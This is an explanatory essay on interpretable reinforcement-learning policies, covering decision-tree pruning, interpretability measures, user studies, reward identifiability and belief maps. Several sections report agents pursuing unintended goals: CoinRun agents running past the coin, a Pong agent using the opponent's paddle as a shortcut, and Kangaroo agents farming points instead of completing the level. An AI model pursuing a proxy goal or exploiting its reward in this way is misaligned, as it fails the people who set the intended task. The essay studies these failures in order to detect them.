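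### From 1,024 leaves to 32

The figure of 236.5 comes from the tree for landing on the Moon with continuous actions. These are some of the steps as Ringer and Tokic's method pruned it:

| Leaves | Average reward | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | ± 95.5 |
| 887 | 226.9 | ± 96.2 |
| 654 | 219.0 | ± 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | ± 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | ± 164.4 |
| 33 | 194.1 | ± 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 | ± 91.0 |
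| 31 | 168.2 | ± 157.2 |
| 29 | 185.3 | ± 130.5 |

The reward falls by more than 40% as the tree is pruned to 116 leaves, but recovers to 87% of its original level at 32 leaves. Pruning to 32 leaves helps readers, who could get through a tree of that size in a few minutes.

It is harder to say how much of the recovery is real. If the spreads are standard deviations, as seems likely, single episodes typically differ from the average by around 100 points or more. Averages over 100 episodes would rarely differ by 68.5 points by chance, but averages over ten easily could. The tree with 32 leaves also stands out from its neighbours, since removing one more leaf lowered the score by 38 points. Its score is probably due partly to luck, because it is the best in a series of noisy measurements.

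Ringer and Tokic saw reward rise during pruning in a few other cases, including the two-part arm. They suggest that some branches of the original trees had fitted accidental details of the recorded data, and that cutting them helped the trees generalise. In most tasks, reward fell slowly at first, then sharply once the tree shrank below a certain size. The three pruning methods produced similar curves, though the one that checks reward kept it highest in most tasks.

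Pole balancing gave the clearest result. In the last illustrated step, the method reduces a tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance. At that size, a person can understand the whole policy at a glance, and the two meanings of simulatability are nearly the same.

### What the pruning record shows and hides

Each accepted cut is recorded with its measured effect. Ringer and Tokic consider this "auditable trail" an advantage over training a small tree from the start. The trail contains experimental evidence, which no decision path does. If the reward collapses when the agent runs again without a branch, the reward depended on something that branch did.

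The result holds only for the tree at the time of the test. Two branches may each compensate for the loss of the other, so either can be removed, but not both. A node that failed the test early on may also become dispensable after other cuts, so the method tests such nodes again. In practice, a long list of removed branches is unlikely to be much help to someone who can't understand a tree with 1,024 leaves.

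A more worrying problem is that pruning can remove branches for rare emergencies. Suppose one branch handles a situation that arises once in 200 episodes, and without it the lander crashes and loses 400 points. Cutting the branch lowers the average by 2 points, far less than the 23.65 allowed in the example. In a test of 100 episodes, there is a 61% chance that the emergency never comes up and the measured loss is zero. The method starts with the least-visited nodes, so this branch would be among the first removed. Ringer and Tokic added the floor because they know some rarely visited nodes are crucial, but it protects a node only if removing that node lowers the measured average enough to breach the floor.

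Bastani and colleagues' decision tree for simplified Pong played perfectly in trial runs even before they added the test that fixed its hidden fault. Pruning based only on reward in such runs could therefore remove that test, since the tree would score just as well without it.

Pruning also changes the policy being explained. The paths of the 32-leaf tree show exactly how that tree lands, but if the larger tree was in control when something went wrong, the small one is only a surrogate for it, with all the problems that surrogates have. Extracting a sufficient reason from a long path avoids this, but it explains only one action at a time. A reader who wants an overview of the policy still needs a small tree.

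### Whether fewer leaves means a clearer tree

Ringer and Tokic measure interpretability by the number of leaves, partly because that number doesn't depend on how the tree is written down. But it can change with how the tree is built, even when the policy stays the same. The enlarged grid tree has four leaves and the one-test tree has two, and both represent the same policy.

Leaf counts also don't show what each test involves. *Literati* (2026) describes trees whose tests can be more complicated than a single threshold. On a dataset about rice, such a tree needed 20 leaves to match the training accuracy of an ordinary tree with 40. On another dataset, a tree with 25 leaves matched an ordinary one with 35. These trees have fewer leaves but more complicated tests, so whether they are easier to read depends on how hard the tests are to understand. MoËT's pole-balancing rule is an extreme case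 because it uses a weighted sum of all four features.

Conditions that allow several values of a feature needn't slow people down, though. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) reports a quiz in which 70 undergraduates on a machine-learning course used different sets of rules to predict two cases. The students needed less than half as long with a compact model that uses such conditions as with two of the older kinds of model. The compact model was also one of the two with the highest accuracy. The quiz used rule sets rather than trees, but the results suggest that people can cope with denser conditions if there are fewer of them.

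Depth is another common measure. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) compared classification trees with a maximum depth of 4 to trees with a maximum depth of 20. The deeper trees were less accurate, and their explanations had far more than the five to nine conditions that an earlier work had suggested as the limit of human understanding. By that standard, even a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves has slightly too many conditions per path, at ten.

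Ringer and Tokic concede that a tree's content may matter more than its size, and that a larger tree with meaningful attributes could be easier to read than a smaller one without them. They also state that studies with human subjects have consistently found trees more interpretable than neural policies. They cite two works for this claim, a position paper on classifiers and Lipton's essay, which, according to Kohler and colleagues, argues that a compact network can be easier to read than a deep tree.

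### Measuring interpretability without people

User studies are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for measurements a computer could make. They object to counting nodes because a single decision passes through only a few of them. They use two measures, one for each meaning of simulatability. The time a computer takes to choose an action is a proxy for the effort of working out one decision by hand, and the size of the policy in bytes is a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

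Such measurements can easily mislead, since code often doesn't show how much computation it does. A network that multiplies large arrays in one command looks short and runs fast. The researchers therefore *unfold* each policy, rewriting it as a plain Python program that carries out its operations one after another. For example, an unfolded linear policy for driving up a hill writes out three weighted sums of position and speed, one for each action, and finds the largest. Before unfolding, policies of the same type got almost the same score however many parameters they had, but afterwards larger ones scored worse, as one would expect.

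They distilled about 40,000 policies in this way, for tasks ranging from pole balancing to Atari games. The policies were linear models, ordinary trees, trees with slanted cuts, or small networks with two layers of 2 to 16 units. Ordinary trees ran faster than networks, but a network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

No type of policy offered the best compromise between reward and interpretability on every task. A small network did best on a Moon-landing task, and a tree did best on Pong. None of the distilled policies could solve Seaquest, an Atari game whose state has 180 features. The number of features in the state was the best predictor of how interpretable a good policy would be, by either measure of interpretability.

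The measures are useful for comparing thousands of policies under the same conditions, but they don't closely match what people find easy. A computer compares two numbers about as fast as it multiplies them, while a person can see immediately that 6.81 is more than 0.81 but would need a pencil to multiply them. Running time therefore probably understates the advantage of a decision path over a weighted sum. The measures can also miss a loss of clarity, since renaming "vertical speed" as "feature 13" can make a policy meaningless to its reader while hardly changing the program's size or speed.

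Kohler and colleagues support their measures by showing that they lead to some of the same conclusions as earlier user studies, such as that trees are easier to understand than equations. This agreement adds no new evidence about people.

### What people have managed to do with trees

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reviews experiments with classifiers and finds the results on model size "limited and conflicting". In an experiment by Huysmans and colleagues (2011), people answered less accurately, more slowly and less confidently when the models were larger. Piltaver and colleagues (2016) also found a clear relationship between the complexity of a decision tree and how well people could interpret it. But in a study of 100 students, who saw models from several tree and rule programs, larger models did not reduce understanding and may have increased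 it, because they showed more steps and more attributes for each decision.

The review suggests that part of the conflict comes from mixing up different aspects of interpretability, such as whether people can parse a rule and whether they find it believable. In a 1993 study, Kononenko found that medical experts rejected the rules from a tree-learning program because the rules were too short. The doctors could presumably read the short rules, but they objected that the rules left out things they had learned from experience to consider. If this is common, a heavily pruned tree could be very easy to simulate and still fail to convince the people who know the task best.

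Accuracy in these experiments also depends on who takes part. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) describes six experiments, with 100 recruits each, on how the length of an explanation and the number of new concepts in it affect accuracy and response time. The researchers kept only participants who could do the task reasonably well, which left 88 and 73 people in the two experiments on length. The researchers acknowledge that this may have raised the accuracy rates. A tree that such a group can follow may be too hard for many of the people who would have to use it.

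Few experiments have used policies from reinforcement learning. Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for balancing a pole: a tree, a list of rules and a network. For each policy, the participants saw five states and had to work out what the agent would do. They then rated how interpretable and usable the policy was. They rated both the tree and the list significantly higher than the network, and finished significantly faster with them.

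To spare the participants, Silva and colleagues had simplified the network by reducing its weights to on-or-off values and removing the nonlinear steps between layers. No one had trained this simplified network to this standard and deployed it. People who saw the full network afterwards consistently said they would have given up. The result on effort is more convincing because the trees did better even against a simplified network. But the study's two hypotheses were about ratings and completion times. The ratings show a preference and the times show less effort, but neither measures understanding, because a person can like the format, finish quickly and still give wrong answers.

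Asking people to predict an action is a more direct test. Qian and Zhao did this in 2025 with 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. The participants saw four states from Ms. Pac-Man and a surrogate tree, and had to infer the action the tree would choose. In 2026, Qian and colleagues reported a study of the same design with 50 people. Both teams recorded accuracy, response time and trust on a five-point scale.

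Anyone who can compare three pairs of numbers can correctly answer one of the four questions in the 2026 paper, without knowing what the features are, what the chosen action does or that the game has ghosts. The question gives feature 2 as 6,187.522, feature 4 as 765.015 and feature 12 as 6,892.513. It seems to belong to the 2025 tree, which tests these features, whereas the 2026 tree starts with feature 13. The root of the 2025 tree tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, which it is. Feature 4 is below the next threshold, 2,304.729, and feature 2 is below the last one, 6,694.608, so the answer is action 7.

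The printed trees also match the policy only loosely. Those in the 2026 paper stop at a depth of three to keep them legible, but the reported rewards come from the full trees. A reader who traces a printed tree correctly may still predict a different action from the full tree's, and the network's action may differ from both. A participant who would "fully rely" on the tree after four such questions has learned that it is easy to follow, which is no reason to believe that it plays well or describes the network correctly.

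Qian and Zhao conclude that their approach substantially improves human understanding of the agent. The comprehension task can't support this conclusion because every participant worked from the same kind of tree. There was no comparison group that used a network, used another type of surrogate or worked without an explanation.

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched two simulated agents search for disaster victims and read plain-language explanations of the agents' behaviour. They judged whether an explanation was reasonable and whether it was helpful, then said what the agent would do next according to the explanation. Asking these questions separately is a good way to distinguish preference from comprehension. The paper also distils the agents' policies into trees, but participants read text, so the study doesn't test whether they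 could have used a tree.

In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), 20 volunteers played a cooperative cooking game with an agent controlled by a tree. Nearly all were new to the game. The experiment tested how well people and the agent worked together, but a partner can be easy to work with even if nobody has looked at its policy.

Correcting a policy is a harder test of understanding than tracing a path to predict its action, because the reader has to recognise that a branch is wrong and know what to put in its place. Kohler and colleagues reported in 2024 that their distilled tree programs could be edited to correct Atari agents that had learned to pursue the wrong goal. But a method's developers know what kind of fault to look for, and a user study would have to test whether an outsider could find and repair the same fault.

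## What a decision path reveals about the goal

To recognise that a branch is wrong, a reader needs some idea of what the policy is supposed to achieve. A short argument concludes that a decision path can't supply it:

1. A decision path consists of conditions on the current state and an action.
2. A goal concerns later states, the ones that the action should bring about or prevent.
3. Conditions on the current state and an action don't settle which later states those are.

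If all three premises are true, a path alone does not state the goal.

A decision tree's input features can include predictions. A tree for Pong, for example, might test where the ball will land. But the path "the ball will land above the paddle, so move up" still doesn't explain why the paddle should be where the ball lands.

A more serious objection is that someone who knows how the world works can follow the tree's actions and see where they lead. In the four-cell world, the one-test tree is "if x ≤ 1, go right; otherwise, go down". The tree doesn't refer to the bottom-right cell, but anyone who knows what each move does can work out that the agent ends up there from every start.

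An agent that ends up in the bottom-right cell also ends up in the right-hand column. Suppose the reward were 1 for every step spent anywhere in that column. The best possible return would be 100 from either right-hand cell and 99 from either left-hand cell. An agent following the tree earns these returns because it enters the column at the first opportunity and never leaves. The tree is therefore optimal for two different goals, and we can't tell which one it serves by running it forward.

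Other rewards can be ruled out. The table compares the tree that tests x with the one that tests y ("if y ≤ 1, go right; otherwise, go down").

| Cells that pay 1 per step | Tree that tests x | Tree that tests y |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-right only | Optimal | Optimal |
| Right-hand column | Optimal | Not optimal |
| Bottom row | Not optimal | Optimal |
| Top-right only | Not optimal | Not optimal |
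| All four | Optimal | Optimal |

A policy therefore gives some information about the goal, but not enough to identify it. Although the two trees perform equally well on the original task, they are consistent with different alternative goals.

### Many rewards fit one policy

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means working out a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Its basic difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of 0 everywhere fits every policy, because all policies then do equally well.

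Less trivial examples come from *potential shaping*. Give each state s any number Φ(s), and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

On the grid, let Φ be 10 in the top-right cell and 0 elsewhere. Moving into that cell from the top left now gives a reward of 9.9, and moving down out of it gives a penalty of 10. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 and cancels the reward. Someone who saw only these rewards might still mistake the top-right cell for a prize. In general, the terms in Φ cancel along any route except for −Φ at the starting state, which is the same for every policy, so the best policies stay the best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) builds on a 1999 proof of this and describes all the changes of reward that leave the optimal policies unchanged.

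For one class of agents, a theorem in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives every reward that fits a policy. These agents receive a bonus for keeping their choices random, so each action a keeps some probability π(a|s) in state s. If the bonus has weight 1, the rewards that fit are

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)],

where v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward, and v is then the value function that goes with it. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a version of the same formula for policies that change over time.

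On the grid, this leaves four numbers to choose freely, one per cell. If they are all 0, the reward for an action is the logarithm of its probability, which is highest for the actions the agent already favours. An agent with that reward would have no goal beyond behaving as it does, but it would behave the same way as an agent heading for the bottom-right cell.

A tree with one action per leaf reveals even less about the goal, because it shows which action the policy takes but not how strongly the policy favours that action over the others.

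The candidate rewards don't depend on how the agent computes its choices. The formula uses the action probabilities and the effects of actions, so a tree and a network with the same policy have exactly the same candidate rewards. A tree is easier to read, but reading it doesn't rule out any of them.

More observations can help reveal an expert's goal. According to *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), watching two or more experts with different discount factors, or in different environments, can under certain conditions determine the reward up to a constant. For example, an expert that starts in the top-left cell of a two-by-two grid and moves right might want the bottom-right cell or either cell in the right-hand column. If a wall is added between the top-right and bottom-right cells, an expert that wants the bottom-right cell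 will go down first, while one that wants the right-hand column will still go right.

But this works only if each expert has adapted to its own environment. The finished one-test tree would go right as before, then push down against the wall forever. An observer would conclude that its goal was the right-hand column, even if the researchers had trained it to reach the bottom-right cell.

Inferring an agent's reward can be useful even when its designers wrote that reward down, because they don't know whether the policy will still serve it when circumstances change. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses a distinction by Amin and Singh to separate harmless differences between rewards from those that may matter. Some rewards, such as a reward and its double, always favour the same behaviour, so which one the agent pursues makes no practical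 difference. Others favour the same behaviour only in the situations the agent has met so far.

### How a path exposed a shortcut in Pong

A path shows which features the tree tested, but not the goal. Some of those features may be ones nobody expected. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports such a case in Atari Pong. In its agents, called SCoBots, all information about the game passes through layers of named quantities before it reaches the tree.

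1. A program lists the objects in the game, with their type, current and previous position, size, colour and orientation.
2. Fixed formulas, which people choose, turn these into relations such as the vertical distance between two objects.
3. A small neural network learns to play from these quantities by reinforcement learning, over 20 million frames.
4. VIPER distils the network into a decision tree, which then chooses the actions.

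In one Pong state, the tree's path relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely left out the ball, even though a player has to hit the ball. The researchers found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball up and down with a slight delay, so the agent could use that paddle to tell where the ball was. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the paddle a more reliable guide.

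The researchers tested this with two altered versions of the game, one where the opponent is invisible but still plays and one where it stops moving after it returns the ball. With the opponent invisible, both the SCoBots and ordinary networks that played from the screen did about as badly as random play. Importance maps, a post-hoc method that highlights influential parts of an image, had marked both paddles and the ball for the ordinary networks, which did not reveal the problem.

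To correct the agents, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained again. The new agents could play with the opponent visible or invisible, and they lost nothing in the ordinary game, where scores run from −21 to 21:

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 |
| Human | 14.6 |
| Network playing from the screen | 16.4 |
| SCoBot with all features | 17.2 |
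| SCoBot without the opponent | 17.5 |

Another remedy left the opponent in and added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. The researchers report that these agents didn't rely on the opponent either.

The path was useful because it suggested what to test, but it could not have settled the question alone, since a feature on a path may be redundant. The test with the invisible opponent is also imperfect, because the agent had never encountered a vanished object and might have played badly for that reason. Making the opponent stand still is a cleaner test because every object remains visible.

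### A wrong cue is not a wrong goal

Delfosse and colleagues describe the Pong case as "goal misalignment", and *HackAtari* (2024), which introduced 50 altered Atari games, likewise treats shortcuts in reinforcement learning as misgeneralised goals. But Langosco and colleagues reserve *goal misgeneralisation* for agents that stay competent in a new situation while pursuing something other than the intended reward. A Pong agent that plays no better than random once its opponent disappears isn't competently pursuing anything. Its behaviour fits an agent that was always trying to return the ball but had a poor way of locating it.

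The path therefore revealed a bad cue, but the researchers had to know Pong to recognize it as bad. Two other games in the same study show how a path can look sensible when the goal is wrong.

In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so the agents learned to do that instead. The SCoBots with all features scored 2,777, close to the human score of 3,035, without completing the level. A decision path such as "a monkey is close, punch" would be reasonable whether the agent was on its way to the joey or staying on the bottom floor to collect points.

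Delfosse and colleagues solved this with an extra reward for progress towards the joey, after which the agents completed the level. The code for that reward gives credit for climbing and for moving left on some floors and right on others, without using the joey's position. So even the reward leaves out the goal, and a reader would need the layout of the level to see where those moves lead.

In Skiing, one decision path sends the skier right because the left-hand flag is more than 15 pixels away. The researchers offer this as a correct action chosen for the right reasons. But when they rewarded an agent only for being close to the two flags, it learned to stop between them, so they had to add a reward for speed. An agent that stops in the gap and one that skis through it would both steer towards it, so this path doesn't show which of the two the agent has learned to do.

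### Altered games and the choice of features

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) later tested more algorithms in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They ran six kinds of network on the version of Pong in which the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent. This change should not make the game harder, but five of the six networks went from winning to losing heavily.

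| Algorithm | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

IMPALA, which used a more complex network, lost so little that the difference could be due to chance. Networks therefore often rely on the opponent, but not always, and finding out which ones did required an experiment.

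The same study covered 17 games, and many of the changes made the games easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, one change stopped all the traffic, and DQN's score fell from 27 to 0. More than 120 people tried 15 of the altered games after practising on the originals, and their scores rose clearly in 13. Of all the agents, the SCoBots lost the least, about 20% overall. But the object-based agents still lost much of their score under most changes to how a game works, as opposed to how it looks.

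It would be tempting to credit the trees for the smaller loss. But SCoBots also differ from ordinary networks in what they take as input, and Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, show how much that can matter without any trees. They trained two types of network on 13 Atari games, giving each either the objects' positions on the screen or their positions relative to an important object, usually the player. On altered games, the networks lost these shares of their scores:

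| Network | Positions on the screen | Relative positions |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 30% | 4% |
| Simple layered network | 62% | 7% |

An ordinary network that saw only pixels lost 7%. So listing objects doesn't by itself make an agent robust, and describing them the wrong way can make the agent do worse than it would with no list.

Trees seem to depend even more than networks on how the game is described. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations between objects and left only the properties of single objects, their trees did worse in six of nine games, while the networks did noticeably worse in only one. An ordinary tree can't subtract one position from another as a network can, so it needs many tests to approximate "the ball is above the paddle" unless someone supplies the difference as a feature.

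Whoever chooses the object from which positions are measured must already know what matters in the game. Derstroff and colleagues built a game of tag in which the agent chases one target among several distractors. The agent made 22.4 catches per episode when positions were measured from the agent itself, 20.7 when they were measured from the target, 1.4 from a fixed landmark, and 0.7 from a distractor. The researchers chose this reference object by hand for each game. A path such as "the target is to the left, turn left" sounds like a description of a chase partly because a person decided that the target was worth measuring.

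### CoinRun, where training fitted two goals

In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. This behaviour fits two goals, "get the coin" and "move right", which could not be distinguished on any training level.

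The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually running past the coin. They remained competent, unlike the Pong agents, so this counts as goal misgeneralisation.

An agent that simply runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so how often an agent gets the coin is a poor guide to whether it is pursuing the coin. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it is better at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues likewise found their agents only somewhat more likely to pick up the coin than an agent that can't see it.

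Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to cope with coins placed anywhere.

The agents' behaviour fits the rule "move right", but they might instead have been heading for the wall. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right.

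PPO, the training method, also produces a *critic*, a second output that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall, before the agent passed through it, and the coin made no detectable difference to them. Reading the goal from these estimates would therefore be misleading, because the reward was for the coin and the policy moved right. Methods that record expected outcomes could mislead in the same way, since an agent's estimates may not match what its policy does.

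Another of their games shows that an agent can also learn to pursue a means as if it were an end. The agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. A path reading "there is a key to the left, go left" would have been correct throughout training, whether the policy treated keys as a means or collected them regardless.

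### Would a tree have shown the difference?

Langosco and colleagues used networks that took pixels as input. Suppose a decision tree controlled the CoinRun agent instead, using named features for the obstacles, the wall and the coin.

A tree-fitting program chooses a test only if it separates training states that call for different actions. If the coin is always at the far right during training, "is the coin to the left?" has the same answer in every state, so the program would never choose it. The resulting tree might be as simple as "if there is an obstacle ahead, jump; otherwise, go right".

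A single path from this tree would look fine, because going right is the correct move in every training level. The whole tree is more informative, because the coin doesn't appear anywhere in it. As long as no other feature depends on the coin, moving it cannot change any action, and a reader could know this before anyone altered a level. With a network, Langosco and colleagues had to move the coin to find out. Likewise, if no test refers to the wall, the agent will keep going right when the wall is permeable.

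This is a real advantage, and it doesn't require the tree to state a goal. The reader compares the features in the tree with the ones that the intended goal should involve, and notices that one is missing. But it works only under some conditions:

- The coin must be on the list of available features. If the designers left it out, its absence from the tree is a fact about their list.
- The features must be distinguishable in training. The coin's distance and the wall's distance were practically the same in every level, so a tree that needs to know when the end is near could test either. If it tests the coin, the reader may wrongly conclude that the agent is after the coin.
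- The tree must be the policy, not a surrogate for a network that may use the wall where the tree uses the coin.

A decision path also can't reveal the goal if the tree's features already assume one. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to go to a yellow line in a maze. When the agents then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, they went for the gem 89% of the time. If a tree had separate features for the direction of the nearest yellow object and of the nearest line, its paths would show which one it used. But if it had a single feature called "direction of the target", its paths would contain only steps such as "the target is to the left, go left". Whatever computed that feature would already have chosen between colour and shape, and the paths wouldn't show which it chose.

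### What lies behind the named features

The features in the Pong experiments were trustworthy because Delfosse and colleagues used a tool called OCAtari to read the objects' positions from the game's memory, so "ball" meant the position the game itself uses. Derstroff and colleagues also assume perfect detection. A robot with a camera would normally need a neural network to find the objects. A person could then read the tree's tests, but not the calculation that produced the numbers in them.

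Delfosse and colleagues simulated a worse detector by making it miss objects 5% of the time and shifting positions by a few pixels. Their object-based networks still learned to play about as well in every game except Kangaroo. This suggests that agents can tolerate random errors, but the test used the networks rather than the trees. The test also didn't include systematic errors, which are more worrying for an explanation.

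Suppose a neural detector has to report the position of Pong's flickering ball to the tree. When the ball is invisible, the opponent's paddle is an excellent clue to the ball's height, so the detector could learn to use it. The tree might then follow the path "the ball is above the paddle, go up", even though its choice still depended on where the opponent was. Removing the opponent from the tree's features would not help, because the detector would still use the opponent to estimate the ball's position. A reader would see a policy that follows the ball, and would have to hide the opponent again to discover that it also depends on the opponent.

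## What must be added to show how a goal is reached

A decision path ends at the action, but the action's purpose lies in what follows. An agent that learns Q-values has some information about this, since each Q-value estimates the return that follows an action. Perhaps someone could infer the agent's expected future from these estimates.

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) use a theorem to argue that no post-hoc method can recover the future an agent expects in a task that has more than one optimal policy. By the future an agent expects, they mean the later states whose rewards went into its Q-values during training.

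Their proof uses a task with two moves, each up or down. The first move earns no reward. Repeating it earns 2, and switching direction earns 1. The two best routes are therefore up-up and down-down, each with a total reward of 2. The starting state has a value of 2 whichever of them the agent has learned to take, so the route can't be inferred from the value.

The example shows that a value alone is not enough when optimal policies tie, but it doesn't support the paper's broader conclusion that "no post-hoc method could generate such explanations". Someone who has all the Q-values and knows where each move leads and how the agent breaks ties can follow the policy step by step. If the agent goes up first, its Q-values in the next state are 2 for up and 1 for down, so it will go up again. The theorem also doesn't cover tasks with a single optimal policy.

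Such a simulation shows what the agent will do and where it will end up. This can differ from what the agent learned to expect, for instance if its training data were unrepresentative or the world has changed since. Yau and colleagues' method records those expectations during training, and the possible difference between expectation and outcome seems a better argument for the method than the theorem.

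### Recording expected visits

The method keeps a second table, called a *belief map*, next to the Q-values. For each state s and action a, the map H(s, a) holds an expected number of visits to every state–action pair from then on, with later visits discounted. After each move, the program updates it as follows:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γ · H(s′, a′) − H(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action with the highest Q-value there, and 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the pair just visited and 0 everywhere else. This is the Q-learning rule with visits in place of rewards. Multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives the Q-value:

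Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[u, b] × R(u, b), summed over all states u and actions b.

The four-cell grid can illustrate this, with a discount factor of 0.9 and an episode that ends after one action in the goal cell. The maps below are for the two best moves from the top-left cell, with the actions in each cell added together.

| Cell | Expected visits after moving right | Expected visits after moving down |
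|---|---|---|
| Top-left | 1 | 1 |
| Top-right | 0.9 | 0 |
| Bottom-left | 0 | 0.9 |
| Bottom-right, the goal | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Only the goal cell gives a reward, so both moves have a Q-value of 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. Unlike the Q-values, the maps show the agent's expected route.

Yau and colleagues prove that the identity holds throughout training if both tables start at zero. Each update then changes both sides of the equation by the same amount. For example, if α is 0.5 and the agent acts in the goal cell for the first time, the map entry for that visit and the Q-value both rise to 0.5. If the agent later moves down from the top-right cell, the expected number of visits to the goal after that move and the move's Q-value both become 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225.

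However, the identity is a weak check on the map. Three of the grid's cells give no reward, so changing their numbers wouldn't affect the Q-value. Swapping the two columns of the table would also leave the identity intact. We can trust a map because the same experiences updated it and the Q-values in the same way. That guarantee doesn't carry over to neural networks, which start from random weights. For these networks, Yau and colleagues train a separate network to approximate the map, and they acknowledge that it could attribute the wrong intention to an agent.

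### When expectation and simulation differ

In a simplified game of blackjack, Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one trained on a small, fixed set of recorded experience. The player's cards totaled 7 and the dealer showed a 5. For each agent, they compared the belief map for taking another card with a forward simulation of the agent's play.

The badly trained agent's map differed from the simulation. The map gave too much weight to going bust, which made the agent stop taking cards early. No single card can take a hand of 7 past 21, so the busts the agent expected must have come from cards drawn later. A simulation of this agent would show that it plays cautiously, but not that it does so because it exaggerates the risk of going bust.

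The agent's map can differ from the simulation even when the agent has learned nothing false. In pole balancing, the researchers divided the four continuous features into 162 combinations of ranges. The simulator started from an exact position and produced the same episode every time, but the agent knew only which combination of ranges it was in. Its map was more spread out than the simulation because many exact positions fit the same ranges.

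In their third task, a taxi has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. Early in an episode, the map showed several possible routes on top of one another, including the outward and return journeys. As the taxi moved, these narrowed to a single shortest path. Subtracting the map for the second-best action from the map for the best one shows how the agent's expected future differs between the two. In one state, the two actions led to separate routes that were equally good, as in the theorem. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

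A belief map is therefore closer to a heat map than to a plan. It adds up visits over all the futures the agent considers likely, so it doesn't show which visits belong to the same future. The maps are also large. The taxi has 500 states and six actions, or 3,000 state–action pairs, and a full map for each pair would require nine million numbers in total. Yau and colleagues suggest recording expected visits to named concepts instead, so that a chess program could explain a move by reporting that it expects the move to lead to a pinned knight.

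The map shows where the agent expects to go, but the reward function is needed to identify which of those states the agent is trying to reach. Yau and colleagues have that function because they trained the agent. An outsider with only the map would have to infer the reward, and many rewards fit the same behaviour.

### Dividing the value by time or by type of reward

A belief map splits a Q-value across states. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) splits it by time step instead, changing the value estimator so that it predicts each of the next N rewards separately. For the grid, 0.81 becomes 0 now, 0 after one move and 0.81 after two. These separate predictions distinguish a small reward soon from a large one later, which the total does not. But the sequence is the same for both routes to the goal,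 so it doesn't show which one the agent expects to take.

Another option is to divide the value by type of reward. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, write the reward as a sum of parts with meaningful names, and the agent learns a Q-value for each part. Anyone can then compare two actions part by part. Suppose a Moon lander fires its main engine when it could have coasted, and the differences between the two actions' Q-values are:

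| Type of reward | Firing minus coasting |
|---|---|
| Avoiding a crash | +12 |
| Staying near the landing zone | +3 |
| Saving fuel | −5 |

Firing the engine is better by 10 overall. To keep the explanation short, Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Avoiding a crash is enough by itself, because its advantage of 12 is larger than the total disadvantage of 5. The explanation is therefore that the lander fired its engine to avoid a crash, even though this used some fuel.

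This is a good answer to someone who asks what the engine was for, and it includes the competing considerations, but it leaves out the steps between firing the engine and landing safely. It also requires a reward with several parts. The grid and CoinRun each have only one type of reward, so in CoinRun a part named "coin" would be the whole value. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, that label would have referred to the goal the designers intended, even as the agent ran past the coin.

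### Trees that store more than an action

These methods all need access to the agent's training. *TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2021) fits a surrogate tree using only recorded states, actions and rewards. Each leaf holds the agent's usual action in that part of the state space, the average return from there, the average change in the state per step, and the probability that the agent will move to each of the other leaves.

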